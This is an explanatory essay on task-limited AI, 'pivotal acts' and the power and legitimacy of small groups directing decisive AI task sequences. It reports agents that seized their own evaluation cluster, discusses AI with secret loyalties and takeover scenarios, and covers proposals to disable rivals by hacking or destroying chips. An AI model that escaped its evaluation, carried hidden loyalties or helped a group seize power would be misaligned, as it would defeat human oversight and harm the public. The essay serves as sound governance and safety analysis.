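# Power and legitimacy of the small group directing a decisive sequence of AI tasks

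## Limited AI tasks, decisive plans and the people who direct them

A task-limited AI is built or operated to do bounded tasks on instruction, and it pursues no goal beyond them. A bounded task, such as translating a contract or designing a pump, has a defined result, a limited scope and an end, after which the system stops. Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people intend, think the first very capable systems should work this way. Many of them also think someone will have to use those systems for something of enormous consequence, most often to keep anyone else from building a dangerous AI. If both views are right, a great deal depends on whoever picks the tasks, because they decide what the AI does after each one and what to do with the result.

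### Why some researchers prefer bounded tasks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an AI that carries out orders a genie, and one that pursues long-term goals on its own a sovereign. *Task-directed AGI*, a page on Arbital, a reference site where Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on alignment, gives several reasons why the genie may be safer to build. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities at least about as broad as a person's.) A genie can check with its user before and during a job, at least where it detects that an instruction is ambiguous. It needs only enough ability for the job at hand, whereas a sovereign would presumably keep improving itself. The job is limited in effort, space and time. The user also has less to explain, since telling a system how to cure cancer without killing patients is hard, but probably easier than fully describing everything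 people value. Even so, the claimed gain is only from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

The advantage disappears if the task has no real end. According to Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, a goal is a task only if there is no series of plans, each taking more effort than the last, that the AI would rate as fulfilling the goal better and better. "Paint as many cars pink as possible" fails this test. "Paint this car pink" can fail too, because a system that scores itself on the probability that the car is pink could go on checking and repainting for ever to push 99.9 per cent a little closer to 100. The test also applies to every process inside the system, so a routine that improves memory efficiency "as far as possible" has an open-ended goal. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Limited AGI*, describes two further obstacles. More ability helps with almost any goal, so designers have to prevent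 every part of the system from seeking it. Removing one ability also achieves little if the system can derive it again from more general ones.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, reached a similar preference by a different argument. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) starts from the observation that AI products already provide services. A translation system may draw on enormous knowledge of the world, but it works in separate episodes, taking in text and returning text each time. He argues that drives towards self-preservation and gathering resources come from final goals of indefinite scope that concern the indefinite future, and not from high intelligence alone. His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* extends this pattern to very large projects. Several AI systems propose rival plans and criticise one another's, people choose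 among the plans, specialised systems carry out the pieces within set budgets, and others monitor the results.

Drexler predicts that senior decision makers will keep their authority unless someone "forcibly" removes them. Commanders and traders may hand tactical control to machines because reaction time matters there, but strategic decisions carry higher stakes and allow more time, and people can evaluate the advice they receive. This is reassuring about AI but gives little reassurance about the decision makers, and Drexler counts the empowerment of bad actors among the risks of his model.

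Researchers disagree about how much the people in charge would decide. In the discussion attached to Arbital's page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that a genie needs a human for every medium- or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical. He preferred a system that predicts what instruction a person would give and acts on the prediction. Yudkowsky replied that predicting human judgement that fully is probably much harder than getting a cautious system to do one job with few side effects. In his version, forecasting the far future "is up to the humans". The choice of design affects where responsibility lies, because Yudkowsky's genie leaves a record of the instructions that particular people gave. Christiano's alternative acts on a model of those people, who would set its direction but consciously make far fewer of the choices.

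Arbital acknowledges that a genie has the drawback of tempting its users for as long as they have it, whereas a sovereign tempts its makers mainly during development, when they may not yet hold any special power.

### Why a safe AI might still have to do something decisive

It is easy to build an AI that is perfectly safe but changes nothing. Arbital's *Pivotal act* gives Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it as examples. The hard part is finding a task narrow enough to make the AI much safer to build but important enough to be worth doing.

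The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that Yudkowsky co-founded, explained in a strategy update why the task has to matter so much. MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. It argued that humanity first needs a stable period in which to learn, because nobody can yet say with confidence what such a future looks like, and anyone who rushes to lock in one idea of it is likely to make catastrophic mistakes. That stable period cannot begin until the end of the acute risk period, during which some AI project could cause a global catastrophe at short notice. Ending the acute risk period takes some new technology, and MIRI expected AGI to arrive before any other technology that could do the job. A project with a safe AI could then automate "a reasonably small set of concrete science and engineering tasks" that together would end the danger.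 MIRI called the system for this a minimal aligned AGI, one that does what its operators intend and has no more capability than the tasks require.

In *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, Rob Bensinger (2018) corrected readers' misunderstandings of this on behalf of MIRI. The chain described how success would most plausibly happen, and MIRI was not planning to build AGI itself. "Minimal" referred to the system's abilities, not to the effort spent on safety. Bensinger wrote that developers should over-engineer the system for safety and keep its abilities few, since every extra ability is one more thing to align and one more point of failure.

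MIRI did not name the tasks or specify who would run the project, which might be anything from a small startup to a large multinational collaboration. One of its requirements for the project was "trustworthy command". Bensinger explained this to mean that everyone in the command structure understands how hard and dangerous alignment is, and that non-technical leaders will not stand in the way if technical leaders need to delete the code or abort. He also wanted a commitment to the common good, with enough moral humility not to act on every idea that sounds good. These standards cover the competence and character of people inside the project, but not who appoints the commanders or whether anyone outside could overrule them.

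Some people who favour bounded AI tasks do not accept that one project must end the danger. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that no actor can be justifiably confident of winning an AI race, and that vast new productive capacity and verifiable defences would give rivals reasons to cooperate.

### What counts as a pivotal act

Alignment writers call the decisive step a pivotal act. Arbital defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The typical example is preventing all other dangerous AI projects. The definition is guarded, meaning that it is deliberately narrow because its writers expected people to stretch it. If someone shows that a favourite project matters less than its supporters thought, the supporters will be strongly tempted to argue that it is still relevant through some long chain of influences.

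Two imagined machines illustrate what makes a technology pivotal. The first is an AI that can only output machine-checked proofs of theorems chosen in advance. It might advance mathematics, which might help alignment research, but it would be one contribution among many, and the race between AI developers would go on as before. The second scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at ten thousand times normal speed, so that each does almost two centuries of work in a calendar week. The researchers might still fail to solve alignment, so the scan would not save the world by itself, but Arbital counts it as pivotal because it changes what the outcome depends on.

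A card game illustrates the same point. Someone deals from a deck until an ace appears. The aces stand for superintelligences, red for good ones and black for ruinous ones. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent is highly desirable but not pivotal, whereas one that raises the red share of the remaining aces from 10 to 90 per cent is pivotal. By this standard, curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis and making a billion dollars on the stock market are all large achievements but not pivotal. Arbital considers a unified world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies a borderline case.

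"Pivotal" once described any event that settled the future, for better or worse, so researchers had no clear term for actions that would settle it well. By late 2021 they were using the word only for good events, and Arbital now reserves "existential catastrophe" for the bad ones. Under this definition, anyone who proposes that a group carry out a pivotal act has already assumed that the plan will work and that its result will be good, though the group can only estimate both beforehand.

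Raemon (2022), in *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, complained that people were applying the term "pivotal act" to anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter answered that a delay can qualify if it comes with a plan for turning the extra time into a lasting good outcome, or if it can last as long as necessary. Raemon agreed, but said the people he had in mind had no such plan. Another commenter wanted to drop the term because he thought it draws people towards single heroic interventions, whereas engineers make a nuclear power plant safe with many layers of defence.

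In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch accepts the goal but questions having a single actor pursue it. He imagines a much more secure internet and a network of devices that fire an electromagnetic pulse to shut down any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. If one institution imposed this on its own, that would be a pivotal act. If several states and companies separately designed, built and installed the devices in different jurisdictions, he would call it a pivotal process. The outcome is the same, but many more people could have refused to take part in the process.

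### The decisive sequence and the directing group

"Pivotal act" is the wrong term for asking whether a plan is rightful, because it assumes the plan is good. A decisive sequence is a series of bounded tasks whose combined results settle a question for the whole world, such as whether anyone else may build advanced AI. It may turn out well or badly. The directing group is the people who choose the tasks and their order and decide how to use the results. Membership depends on making those decisions, not on job title. An engineer who types in an instruction that someone else chose is outside the group, while an investor or minister who can decide what the AI does next belongs to it. The group might be a chief executive and three colleagues, an office in a defence ministry, or a committee of several governments.

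A hypothetical case makes this concrete. A group wants to stop every other large AI training run, the long computation on thousands of chips that produces a new model, for ten years. It has a task-limited AI do five jobs and keeps the sixth step for itself:

1. The AI maps the world's large data centres.
2. It designs a tamper-evident meter for AI chips, a device that records how much computation a chip does and shows whether anyone has interfered with it.
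3. It plans the meter's mass production.
4. It drafts a treaty that would require the meters, and predicts how each government will respond to it.
5. It designs a remote off-switch for metered chips.
6. The group decides when to use the switch, and against whom.

The first five steps are bounded tasks, or can be if the group words them carefully. A search for every large data centre could go on indefinitely, so the group has to say what size counts as large and when to stop looking. The forecast of government responses also needs a stopping point, because more effort could always refine it a little. None of these steps requires the AI to judge whether a ten-year halt is a good idea.

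None of these tasks makes anyone powerful on its own. The map resembles a market survey. The meter is a set of drawings until a factory builds it and somebody has a reason to install it. Governments can ignore a draft treaty, and an off-switch for metered chips does nothing unless metered chips are in use. Any power comes from one group getting all the results, in that order, and also controlling the sixth step.

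According to the argument in the replies to Raemon, a ten-year halt is a pivotal act only if there is also a plan for what happens during those years, such as solving the alignment problem before training resumes. The list includes no such plan. If the group makes one, it will also decide how the world uses the time, who may do the research, and when the halt has served its purpose.

Any such group raises the questions of what power it holds over everyone outside it, what right it has to that power, and who, if anyone, controls it.

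## How control of the sequence becomes power over everyone else

A directing group can become very powerful even if the AI has no ambitions of its own. The group can make everyone else dependent on it through the tasks it chooses and the results it combines or keeps to itself.

### What the group decides

Software security is a simple case because the AI ability already exists. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, points out that AI systems can now discover a huge range of weaknesses in important software, so developers have to rely on AI to find and repair them in time. Suppose one group has a much better system of this kind than anyone else. It chooses whose software to examine, and the hospitals it never chooses stay exposed. It also sets the order of repairs, so its own country's power grid might be fixed a year before a neighbour's. By combining a list of unrepaired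 flaws with a forecast of which governments depend on the affected programs, it can work out which governments are likely to be vulnerable. It can also keep the list secret. Each of these tasks is bounded, and an honest engineer could do any one of them in good conscience.

Choosing tasks also determines which options the rest of the world can consider. People outside the group can object to a proposal, but they will rarely know about a solution that the group never asked the AI to look for. The order matters because an early result changes what others can do about a later one. If a government first hears of a new control device when a million units are already in use, it can only decide how to react, whereas it could have bargained over the design while the device was still a drawing.

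Withholding AI help may turn out to be the greatest of these powers. Cotra compares the situation to police needing cars once criminals have them. She expects people to need AI to catch AI-run fraud, filter AI-written propaganda and guard against armed drones. A group with the best system would then have power over everyone who needs protection without having to threaten anyone, because it could choose whom to help.

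This power depends on other people having nothing comparable. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that if everyone had the strongest capabilities, different actors could keep one another in check and a small group would still struggle to take over a country. Cotra wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all been within a few months of one another. A lead that short gives little power as long as a few months of progress make little difference. Forethought expects this to change when AI does most of the research that improves AI, because a lead of a few months could then mean having a much more capable system.

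### Why nobody sees the whole from one task

A person who carries out or approves a single task usually can't tell what the sequence is for, because the same task can serve many purposes. The map of data centres in the earlier example would be as useful to an energy ministry as to a group that wanted to halt other people's AI projects.

The features that make a bounded task safer also remove context. A reviewer can check that the result is correct, that the AI stayed within its limits and that it stopped. Every task in a sequence could pass these checks even if the reviewer would have refused to help with the sequence as a whole. This can happen without anyone lying, since the group may choose its fifth task only after seeing the result of the fourth, and so have had no overall purpose to disclose when somebody approved the first.

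Large organisations have always divided work in this way, but their employees talk to one another. Someone in purchasing can mention an odd order to a friend in engineering, and together they can work out what is going on. An AI that works in separate episodes can't connect its tasks like this unless somebody arranges for it to keep a record across them.

The AI is therefore in much the same position as the human reviewer. Forethought points out that an AI system may lack the context to judge whether an action is illegal. Giving it more context would help, but a system that decides whether to follow its instructions by investigating their purpose is less like the limited tool that alignment researchers wanted. The task-limited design leaves that judgement to people, and only the directing group is sure to have the information needed to make it.

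### How AI removes veto points

Until now, anyone who wanted to seize power has needed many people's help. Even dictators rely on soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the state and workers to keep the economy going, and Forethought argues that this dependence spreads power through society. A veto point is any person or body that can stop a plan by refusing to go along with it. Someone who can't stop the plan directly may still have a veto in practice, by leaking it to someone who can.

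Suppose a plan needs *n* people, each of whom refuses with probability *q*, and one refusal stops it. If the refusals are independent, the chance that nobody refuses is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls exponentially as *n* grows.

With *q* at 0.02, even a very compliant group is an obstacle if it is large. If a plan needs 500 people, the probability that nobody refuses is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 25,000. If it needs ten people, the probability is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. It falls below one half at 35 people. The model gives everyone the same chance of refusing, so the small plan is more likely to go ahead only because it needs fewer people.

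The 0.02 is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If each person refuses with probability 0.2, all ten people in a group go along with the plan only about 11 times in 100. Ten decent people who understand what they are joining may be a better safeguard than several hundred who don't.

The independence assumption also hides a good deal. People's decisions to refuse have common causes, such as whether a war is on, whether the leader is popular, or whether the order looks legal. Imagine that nine times in ten the circumstances are such that everyone goes along, and that one time in ten each person refuses with probability 0.2. The average chance of refusal is still 0.02, but the number of participants almost stops mattering:

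| People needed | Chance nobody refuses, if decisions are independent | Chance nobody refuses, if circumstances sway everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 0.00004 | 0.90 |

The real situation lies somewhere between these columns. If participants all trust the same leader or fear the same enemy, they protect the public far less well than the independent calculation suggests. People's choices also depend on what they expect others to do. Forethought attributes the rarity of military coups in mature democracies partly to soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions and their expectation that other soldiers will be loyal too. A plotter can recruit hardly anyone while that expectation is strong, but many soldiers could change sides quickly if it breaks.

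The calculation also assumes that a single refusal would stop the plan, though a leader can often replace someone who refuses. On average, ten of the 500 people would refuse, and a leader who could replace up to 20 would overcome the refusals more than 99% of the time. A leak is harder to recover from, since one person can warn the public, so the number of people who know about a plan can matter more than the number who work on it.

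Dividing the work into bounded tasks can remove nearly all of a group's veto points even if nearly all of its staff remain. Suppose 500 people contribute to a sequence and only ten of them know its purpose. If the other 490 see nothing to object to, they offer almost no protection, and the chance of the plan going ahead is again close to 0.82.

Replacing the staff removes the veto points, unless the AI systems can refuse. Some current systems turn down requests, but thousands of copies of one model are closer to one veto point than to thousands, because their shared training makes them likely to agree with one another. Forethought also argues that strikes and civil disobedience could stop working, since a government with an AI workforce could carry on without the strikers. A new ruler could later replace even loyal supporters of the coup.

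Control of the sequence could become power over everyone else without anyone planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests reliably only because they needed human participation. As machines become more competitive, decision makers come under pressure to use fewer people, and rivals eventually displace those who resist. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits, for example, has less reason to care whether its citizens prosper. The paper describes people in general losing influence without a coordinated seizure of power. But the same process would also help a directing group, because ordinary cost-cutting would already have removed many of the people who might have refused to cooperate.

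People may keep the power to block a plan longest in physical work, because somebody has to build, move and install whatever the AI designs. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, and that mass production might bring this below $1, though robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task. Until then, a plan that depends on factories also depends on factory workers, suppliers and customs officers, although most of them will see only their own part of it.

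### Loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought identifies three factors that would make it easier for a small group to use AI to seize a country: AI systems loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities.

AI systems could become loyal to a leader without anyone plotting it. Forethought imagines an AI project that replaces its senior engineers with a system trained to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but managers persuade the company that these would hurt productivity, so the system will carry out unethical orders that the engineers it replaced might have refused. In another case, an army buys robots that must obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict.

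Leaders have everyday reasons to want obedient systems, and Forethought acknowledges that they often have legitimate authority too. This makes it hard to specify how the systems should behave. Laws, instructions and moral norms conflict, and in a constitutional crisis authorities may disagree about what the law requires. A war or other emergency would leave less time to examine what the systems should do.

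An AI with a secret loyalty would appear to serve an institution while working for someone else, most probably an executive at a leading AI project. Forethought judged in April 2025 that building one into a prominent system without anyone noticing would be very difficult, because researchers could then train only basic deception into a system and the work took many people. Both obstacles could shrink if AI systems take over AI development. A compromised generation of systems could pass the loyalty to the next one, and few people would be in a position to notice. Detection methods will also improve, though auditors may have weaker AI than the company they examine.

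Exclusive access is the simplest of the three. Forethought expects the number of leading AI projects to fall as training costs rise and governments consider merging projects for security. It also expects access within each project to narrow. In April 2025 many employees could use new models before the public, often in versions with few restrictions. As systems become more dangerous, companies have good reasons to limit this access, but a chief executive or a minister may be able to claim an exemption. Once AI systems do the research, few human researchers need access.

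These factors reinforce one another. A leader with sole use of a brilliant AI adviser can ask it how to get obedient systems into the army. Obedient systems inside an AI company can help build secret loyalties into the systems the company sells. Those systems can then give full effort to the person they secretly serve and do worse work for everyone else.

Forethought illustrates the combination with a fictional American project called Prometheus, set in 2030. Its head, Dr Nathan Reeves, gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that defence officials will turn the technology into weapons, and he follows his AI adviser's suggestion to make all future systems secretly loyal to him. The armed forces test these systems, find nothing wrong and adopt them. When the president moves to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround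 the White House and declares himself head of state.

The human checks in the story fail in different ways. The researchers have lost their jobs, the military testers can refuse but lack the information they would need to do so, and the generals, who have that information by the end, cannot countermand the machines. Reeves also begins with an aim that many people would share. But the story is only a scenario, so it doesn't show how often real institutions would fail in so many places at once.

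The three factors do not apply equally to a task-limited AI. An AI with a secret loyalty has a hidden aim that outlasts any particular task, so it is not task-limited, even if its builders say it is. A task-limited AI could be loyal to a leader only in the sense that it follows whoever is entitled to instruct it, so much depends on whether that is one person or several. Exclusive access to an AI gives a group a great advantage over everyone else even if the AI is limited, honest and perfectly safe, and nothing in the AI's design prevents this.

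Forethought adds that all three factors require AI far beyond what existed in April 2025, and that AI systems loyal to one person, openly or secretly, become a danger mainly after governments and armies have adopted them. The danger from exclusive access doesn't depend on that adoption, since a group might use it to develop weapons, break into other people's systems, or get better political advice than its opponents.

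### How much work a few people could direct

Forethought roughly estimates that if AI systems become as computationally efficient as the human brain, an AI company could likely afford to run between one and ten billion copies by 2030. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would equal 5 to 50 billion workers. Even if the result were a thousand times lower, a small group of executives would be in charge of the equivalent of at least five million workers, more than any private company has ever employed.

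Researchers closer to the technology have grown more worried about the speed of change since then. In a set of public lectures, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) predicted much faster gains within a year or two as AI starts to automate AI research in the way it has already automated mathematics. He thought this could soon lead to billions of AI agents that outperform the best people at almost everything. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and previously headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. The prediction is his own judgement about where research is heading.

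A count of that kind would still need careful interpretation, because the number of people who can still stop the work is a better indicator of power than the amount of work each person directs. An engineer who supervises a thousand agents may need a colleague to approve the results, a security team to grant access and a manager to pay for the computing. The ratio of machines to people would be enormous, but at least three other people could still stop the work. At another company with the same ratio, the engineer might need nobody's permission.

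A directing group can use AI to control others only if it can control the AI, and directing many agents is easier than keeping track of them. Nobody can read everything that a thousand fast agents produce, so the supervisor checks a sample and trusts the rest. In a 2026 incident known as the Hugging Face hack, after a company that hosts AI models, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained control of the computer cluster that ran their own evaluation. Christiano thinks the episode followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. The people who had set the agents their tasks were nominally in charge throughout.

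### The cost of an AI that reliably obeys

Solving the alignment problem makes the directing group stronger. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) examines this tension. An advanced AI that is not aligned might disempower humanity, but an aligned one will serve whoever controls it, including people with thoughtless or malicious aims.

The case for the first danger is that power, like ability, helps with almost any goal, so a sufficiently capable system would have a reason to acquire it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider the objection that extreme power seldom serves a goal much better than moderate power does, and that trying to get it has serious downsides. They reply that the downsides would be small for a vastly superior system, and that extreme power does help with open-ended goals such as "maximize pleasure", which, unlike "have fun tonight", have no limit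 in time or space.

The second danger, that people use AI to set up a dictatorship, arises only if they can get the AI to do what they ask. If they can, and nobody else has a similar system, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think those people would hold an unparalleled concentration of power, and that plausibly no human being can be trusted with it. If several people had such systems, any of them might try to subjugate the rest.

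Limiting an AI to bounded tasks can reduce the danger that it will seek power itself, but not the danger that people will use it to gain power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung assume an AI that pursues goals, and part of their reply to the objection relies on those goals being open-ended. A bounded task is much more like "have fun tonight", so, as Drexler argued, a system that stops at the end of each task has far less reason to gather power. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also argue that a system capable of planning may see that power is useful as a means, so designers would still have to confirm that it does not pursue power within a task. The people who give the orders can still want power for open-ended reasons, and the AI will help them one task at a time.

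Gaining power this way is somewhat harder with a task-limited AI, because the group has to supply the plan itself, whereas an ambitious AI might work out the rest of the plan from a single vague command. Planning takes competence, and probably more people than giving a single command would. This could be a weak safeguard, however, because drawing up a plan is also a bounded task that the group could give to its AI, and Forethought lists strategic planning among the skills in which future AI could surpass top experts.

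Suppose, for illustration, that an AI that disobeys has a 0.5 probability of causing an AI takeover, and one that obeys has a 0.2 probability of leading to catastrophic misuse. If the AI has an even chance of obeying, the risk of takeover is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and the risk of misuse is 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.10. If better research raises the chance that it obeys to 0.9, the risk of takeover falls to 0.05 and the risk of misuse rises to 0.18. The research is worth doing because it lowers total risk from 0.35 to 0.23, but most of the remaining risk then comes from people misusing the AI.

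With these numbers, more obedience is an improvement as long as misuse is less likely than takeover would have been. The gain shrinks as the people in control become less trustworthy, so two groups with identical technology could face very different risks. The example assumes that the two catastrophes are equally bad, which is debatable, and that the chance of misuse stays the same as the AI improves. But people may be more likely to try to seize power when it becomes easier.

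Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the dilemma a tradeoff that depends on context and needs empirical study. They think some approaches to alignment could in principle reduce the risk of takeover without increasing the risk of misuse, but that many current techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly make catastrophic misuse easier. An AI that follows its operator's wishes and an AI that respects limits on what any operator may ask are both aligned with somebody, but only the first will do whatever its operator wants.

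Forethought argues that the dangers of a human coup and an AI takeover can overlap. A group might attempt a coup with an AI that only appears to obey, and might succeed for a while before the AI took power for itself. Misuse therefore requires less than full alignment, because the AI only has to cooperate for long enough. A directing group that wrongly believes its AI is task-limited could expose everyone to both dangers in turn.

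### Who the group would be

Power is shared unequally now, but it is still far from this concentrated. According to *Extreme power concentration*, an introduction to the problem by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, no country earns more than a quarter of the world's GDP and no company earns as much as 1 per cent. Over two billion people live in electoral democracies, though almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. To control the future, a few people would have to overcome a great many others who hold some power today.

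Forethought's 2025 study identifies leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to stage a coup with AI. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) tries to estimate how likely the different routes are. It gives a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person, arrives this century and that researchers solve alignment.

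Heads of government are involved in most of the 23 per cent. In one of the two largest routes, an autocracy pulls ahead of the democracies in AI. In the other, the leader of a democracy joins forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 per cent, mainly because the company's own government can notice a firm growing dangerously strong and step in. The two largest routes avoid that obstacle because the government is either pursuing the power for itself or working with the company.

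If the routes do not overlap, about 15 of the 23 percentage points come from routes that involve more than a company leader. This is a reason to doubt the picture of a lone chief executive with a brilliant AI, though the remaining 8 per cent is still very large for an outcome of this kind. Cotra's warning that the leading AI company could gain unprecedented power is compatible with this split, because a company that cannot defeat its government could still have great influence over it, and a head of government who wanted to act through the company would need its cooperation.

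The figures are one writer's personal estimates, with wide ranges. They combine intuition with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed intuitions. The model can make these judgements consistent with one another without making them accurate, and there is no record of similar events to test them against. The threshold of 25 people is also arbitrary, since a world run by 40 people would hardly be safer than one run by 24.

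The earlier estimate depends heavily on the condition that alignment succeeds. Christiano thinks the chance of an AI takeover would be roughly 50 per cent if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, although he hopes the world will do better. His figure applies to that reckless path, and a takeover is not quite the same as a failure of alignment. But someone who gave alignment an even chance of failing would have to halve the earlier estimate to about 12 per cent, still assuming superintelligence, and then add something for groups that seized power with AI systems they did not fully control. The overall chance is lower still for anyone who doubts that superintelligence will arrive this century.

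The group might also be hard to identify. Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours a scenario in which the United States continues to hold elections. The candidate who offers the most generous material benefits wins, and people accept this because they are getting richer. Behind the scenes, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment, and shapes what people hear and believe. None of them needs to hold office, so voters couldn't remove them through an election.

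## The argument that a few people must act alone

Most people would want to stop a handful of others from gaining this much power. Some alignment researchers have nevertheless argued that the people who first control a safe and very capable AI will have to use it on their own to keep everyone else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky made the best-known case for this in 2022, and he had gone over much of the ground in September 2021 in a long written exchange with the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Critch, in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), reported hearing a version of it from dozens of people. The full argument has five steps:

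1. AI far more capable than people could kill everyone unless its builders align it with great care.
2. If the first careful project succeeds but lets the others continue, one of the others will eventually build an AI that kills everyone.
3. Only a drastic act, which itself takes very powerful AI, can prevent this.
4. Governments and publics will not do what is necessary in time.
5. So the people who have the first safe AI must carry out the act themselves.

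Yudkowsky did not present the argument in exactly this form. He wrote that the first few projects to have AGI must carry out a pivotal act, and his usual example was to burn every GPU, the type of chip that most AI developers use. He said he did not advocate this and meant it as a mild overestimate of the power that the real act would take. He told Ngo that he had another act in mind, which it would be easier to align an AI to perform but which was just as far outside what the public would currently accept.

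Critch had met at least a dozen people who went further and, when pressed, said that AI companies should shut down their rivals by force because nobody else would. The methods he lists include hacking into competitors' computers to destroy their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their chips, and making threats after demonstrating a frightening new capability.

### Whether someone else would build the dangerous AI

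Critch accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that a disaster is likely if other projects continue indefinitely. But where others say that "the group allows" those projects to continue, he would say that "the world allows" them to. His wording implies that many people could act to stop them, not only the group.

Yudkowsky guessed that within two years of the first actor becoming able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well, because AI chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He thought an agreement among the largest developers to hold back would only postpone the problem, because smaller and smaller groups would become able to build AGI. The one exception he allowed was a complete worldwide halt to progress in both computer hardware and software.

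A commenter on Critch's essay asked why the leading project could not protect everyone, for instance by supplying vaccines against engineered viruses, threatening to shut down any AI that attacked people, or helping rivals settle their conflicts. The commenter conceded that attackers often have the advantage, and that a careful project might lose its lead because caution takes time. MIRI's governance researchers are pessimistic about a similar idea, heavy investment in defensive technology. They note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that biological weapons appear much easier to make than to defend against. One example doesn't show that attack will be easier than defence in general, but a single weapon that nobody can defend against might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

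The second step also depends on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, the later projects will probably manage it too, and nobody needs to stop them. If it is extremely hard, the careful project will probably fail as well, and its attempt to do something drastic with its AI could cause the catastrophe it wanted to prevent. A plan to act alone makes most sense if alignment is hard enough that careless developers would fail but careful ones could succeed.

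Yudkowsky's own view was close to the "extremely hard" end, and he recommended the decisive task as a desperate measure. He wrote that he would gladly take an AGI that completed it with less than an even chance of killing over a billion people.

### Why a weak AI would not be enough

The most distinctive claim in Yudkowsky's case comes in the third step, where he concludes that "there are no pivotal weak acts." The line is from a passage of *AGI Ruin* that Critch quotes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. A passively safe system is too weak to do great harm even if its aims are wrong. Arbital's painted rock is passively safe, but it can't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI.

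He reasons that if a weak AI could do the job, people could probably do it already. They can't, because they face opponents of roughly equal ability who don't want them to succeed. The group therefore needs a system that can work out things its members never could, and weakness will not keep such a system safe. He compares it to the core of a nuclear reactor, which stays safe only while its operators actively maintain the conditions that prevent a meltdown.

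An AI limited to one task can still have the ability to do others. Yudkowsky's analogy is that a system trained to drive red cars will also be able to drive blue ones. An AI that can design machines to find and destroy every GPU could probably design other dangerous machines too. Its operators would be relying on it to stay within the task, and they couldn't rehearse, because the rest of the world would notice the first failed attempt.

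In the 2021 exchange, Ngo looked for exceptions, such as an AI that makes faster progress on alignment than people can. Yudkowsky thought this even more dangerous than an AI that designs microscopic machines, because it would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail. Ngo also thought an AI could become far better than any person at proving theorems without having goals in the wider world. Yudkowsky replied that if someone could save the world with theorems alone, that would immediately become the obvious research to pursue, but he didn't know how to build even a theorem-proving AI without killing everyone.

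Ngo also suggested two political uses of AI. It could help monitor every potential AGI project, so that the United States and China could work together without each worrying that the other was racing in secret. It could also help produce demonstrations of the danger that would frighten the most important decision makers into slowing progress. Yudkowsky answered that governments would never agree to strict enough monitoring, and that the monitoring they would accept would not work for long. He added that AI would contribute little to the monitoring, so there was no reason to wait for it. He thought that arguments powerful enough to make the demonstrations work would amount to superhuman manipulation, which is about the worst thing to try to align.

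Anyone proposing a plan that needs only a little extra cleverness should explain why it can't be done now. One possible explanation is that it takes too much labour, which even a fairly weak AI could change. For example, people know how to check the activity logs of every large data centre every day, but the work is dull and expensive. Persuasion also doesn't always require manipulation. Someone who sees an AI break out of a test has learned something true, and doesn't need a superhuman argument to become worried.

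Yudkowsky could reasonably reply that cheap inspections are useless if governments won't let the inspectors in, but that reply no longer relies on the limits of weak AI. He objects to Ngo's political suggestions largely because he expects governments not to cooperate, so this part of the third step depends on the fourth.

### Critch's objection

Critch argues that even if the dangers are real, it does not follow that the group should shut down its rivals itself. A company will probably develop other surprising capabilities before it reaches AGI. It can show them to influential people who have no stake in the race and who had not thought such things possible or worth worrying about. Those people can then help design and introduce regulation. The company can still offer advice and technology, but it doesn't have to do all the work or make all the judgement calls.

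Critch thinks humanity should be able to destroy AI hardware quickly if, say, an AGI leaks on to the internet. He would prefer non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses to explosives, which would do much more damage to everything else. But he does not want AI developers to be the ones planning to build such a capability. Invading other people's property is dangerous in itself, and an AGI that planned or carried out the invasion might be deceptive in ways its developers did not understand. He thinks even the intention would do harm, because it would frighten rivals.

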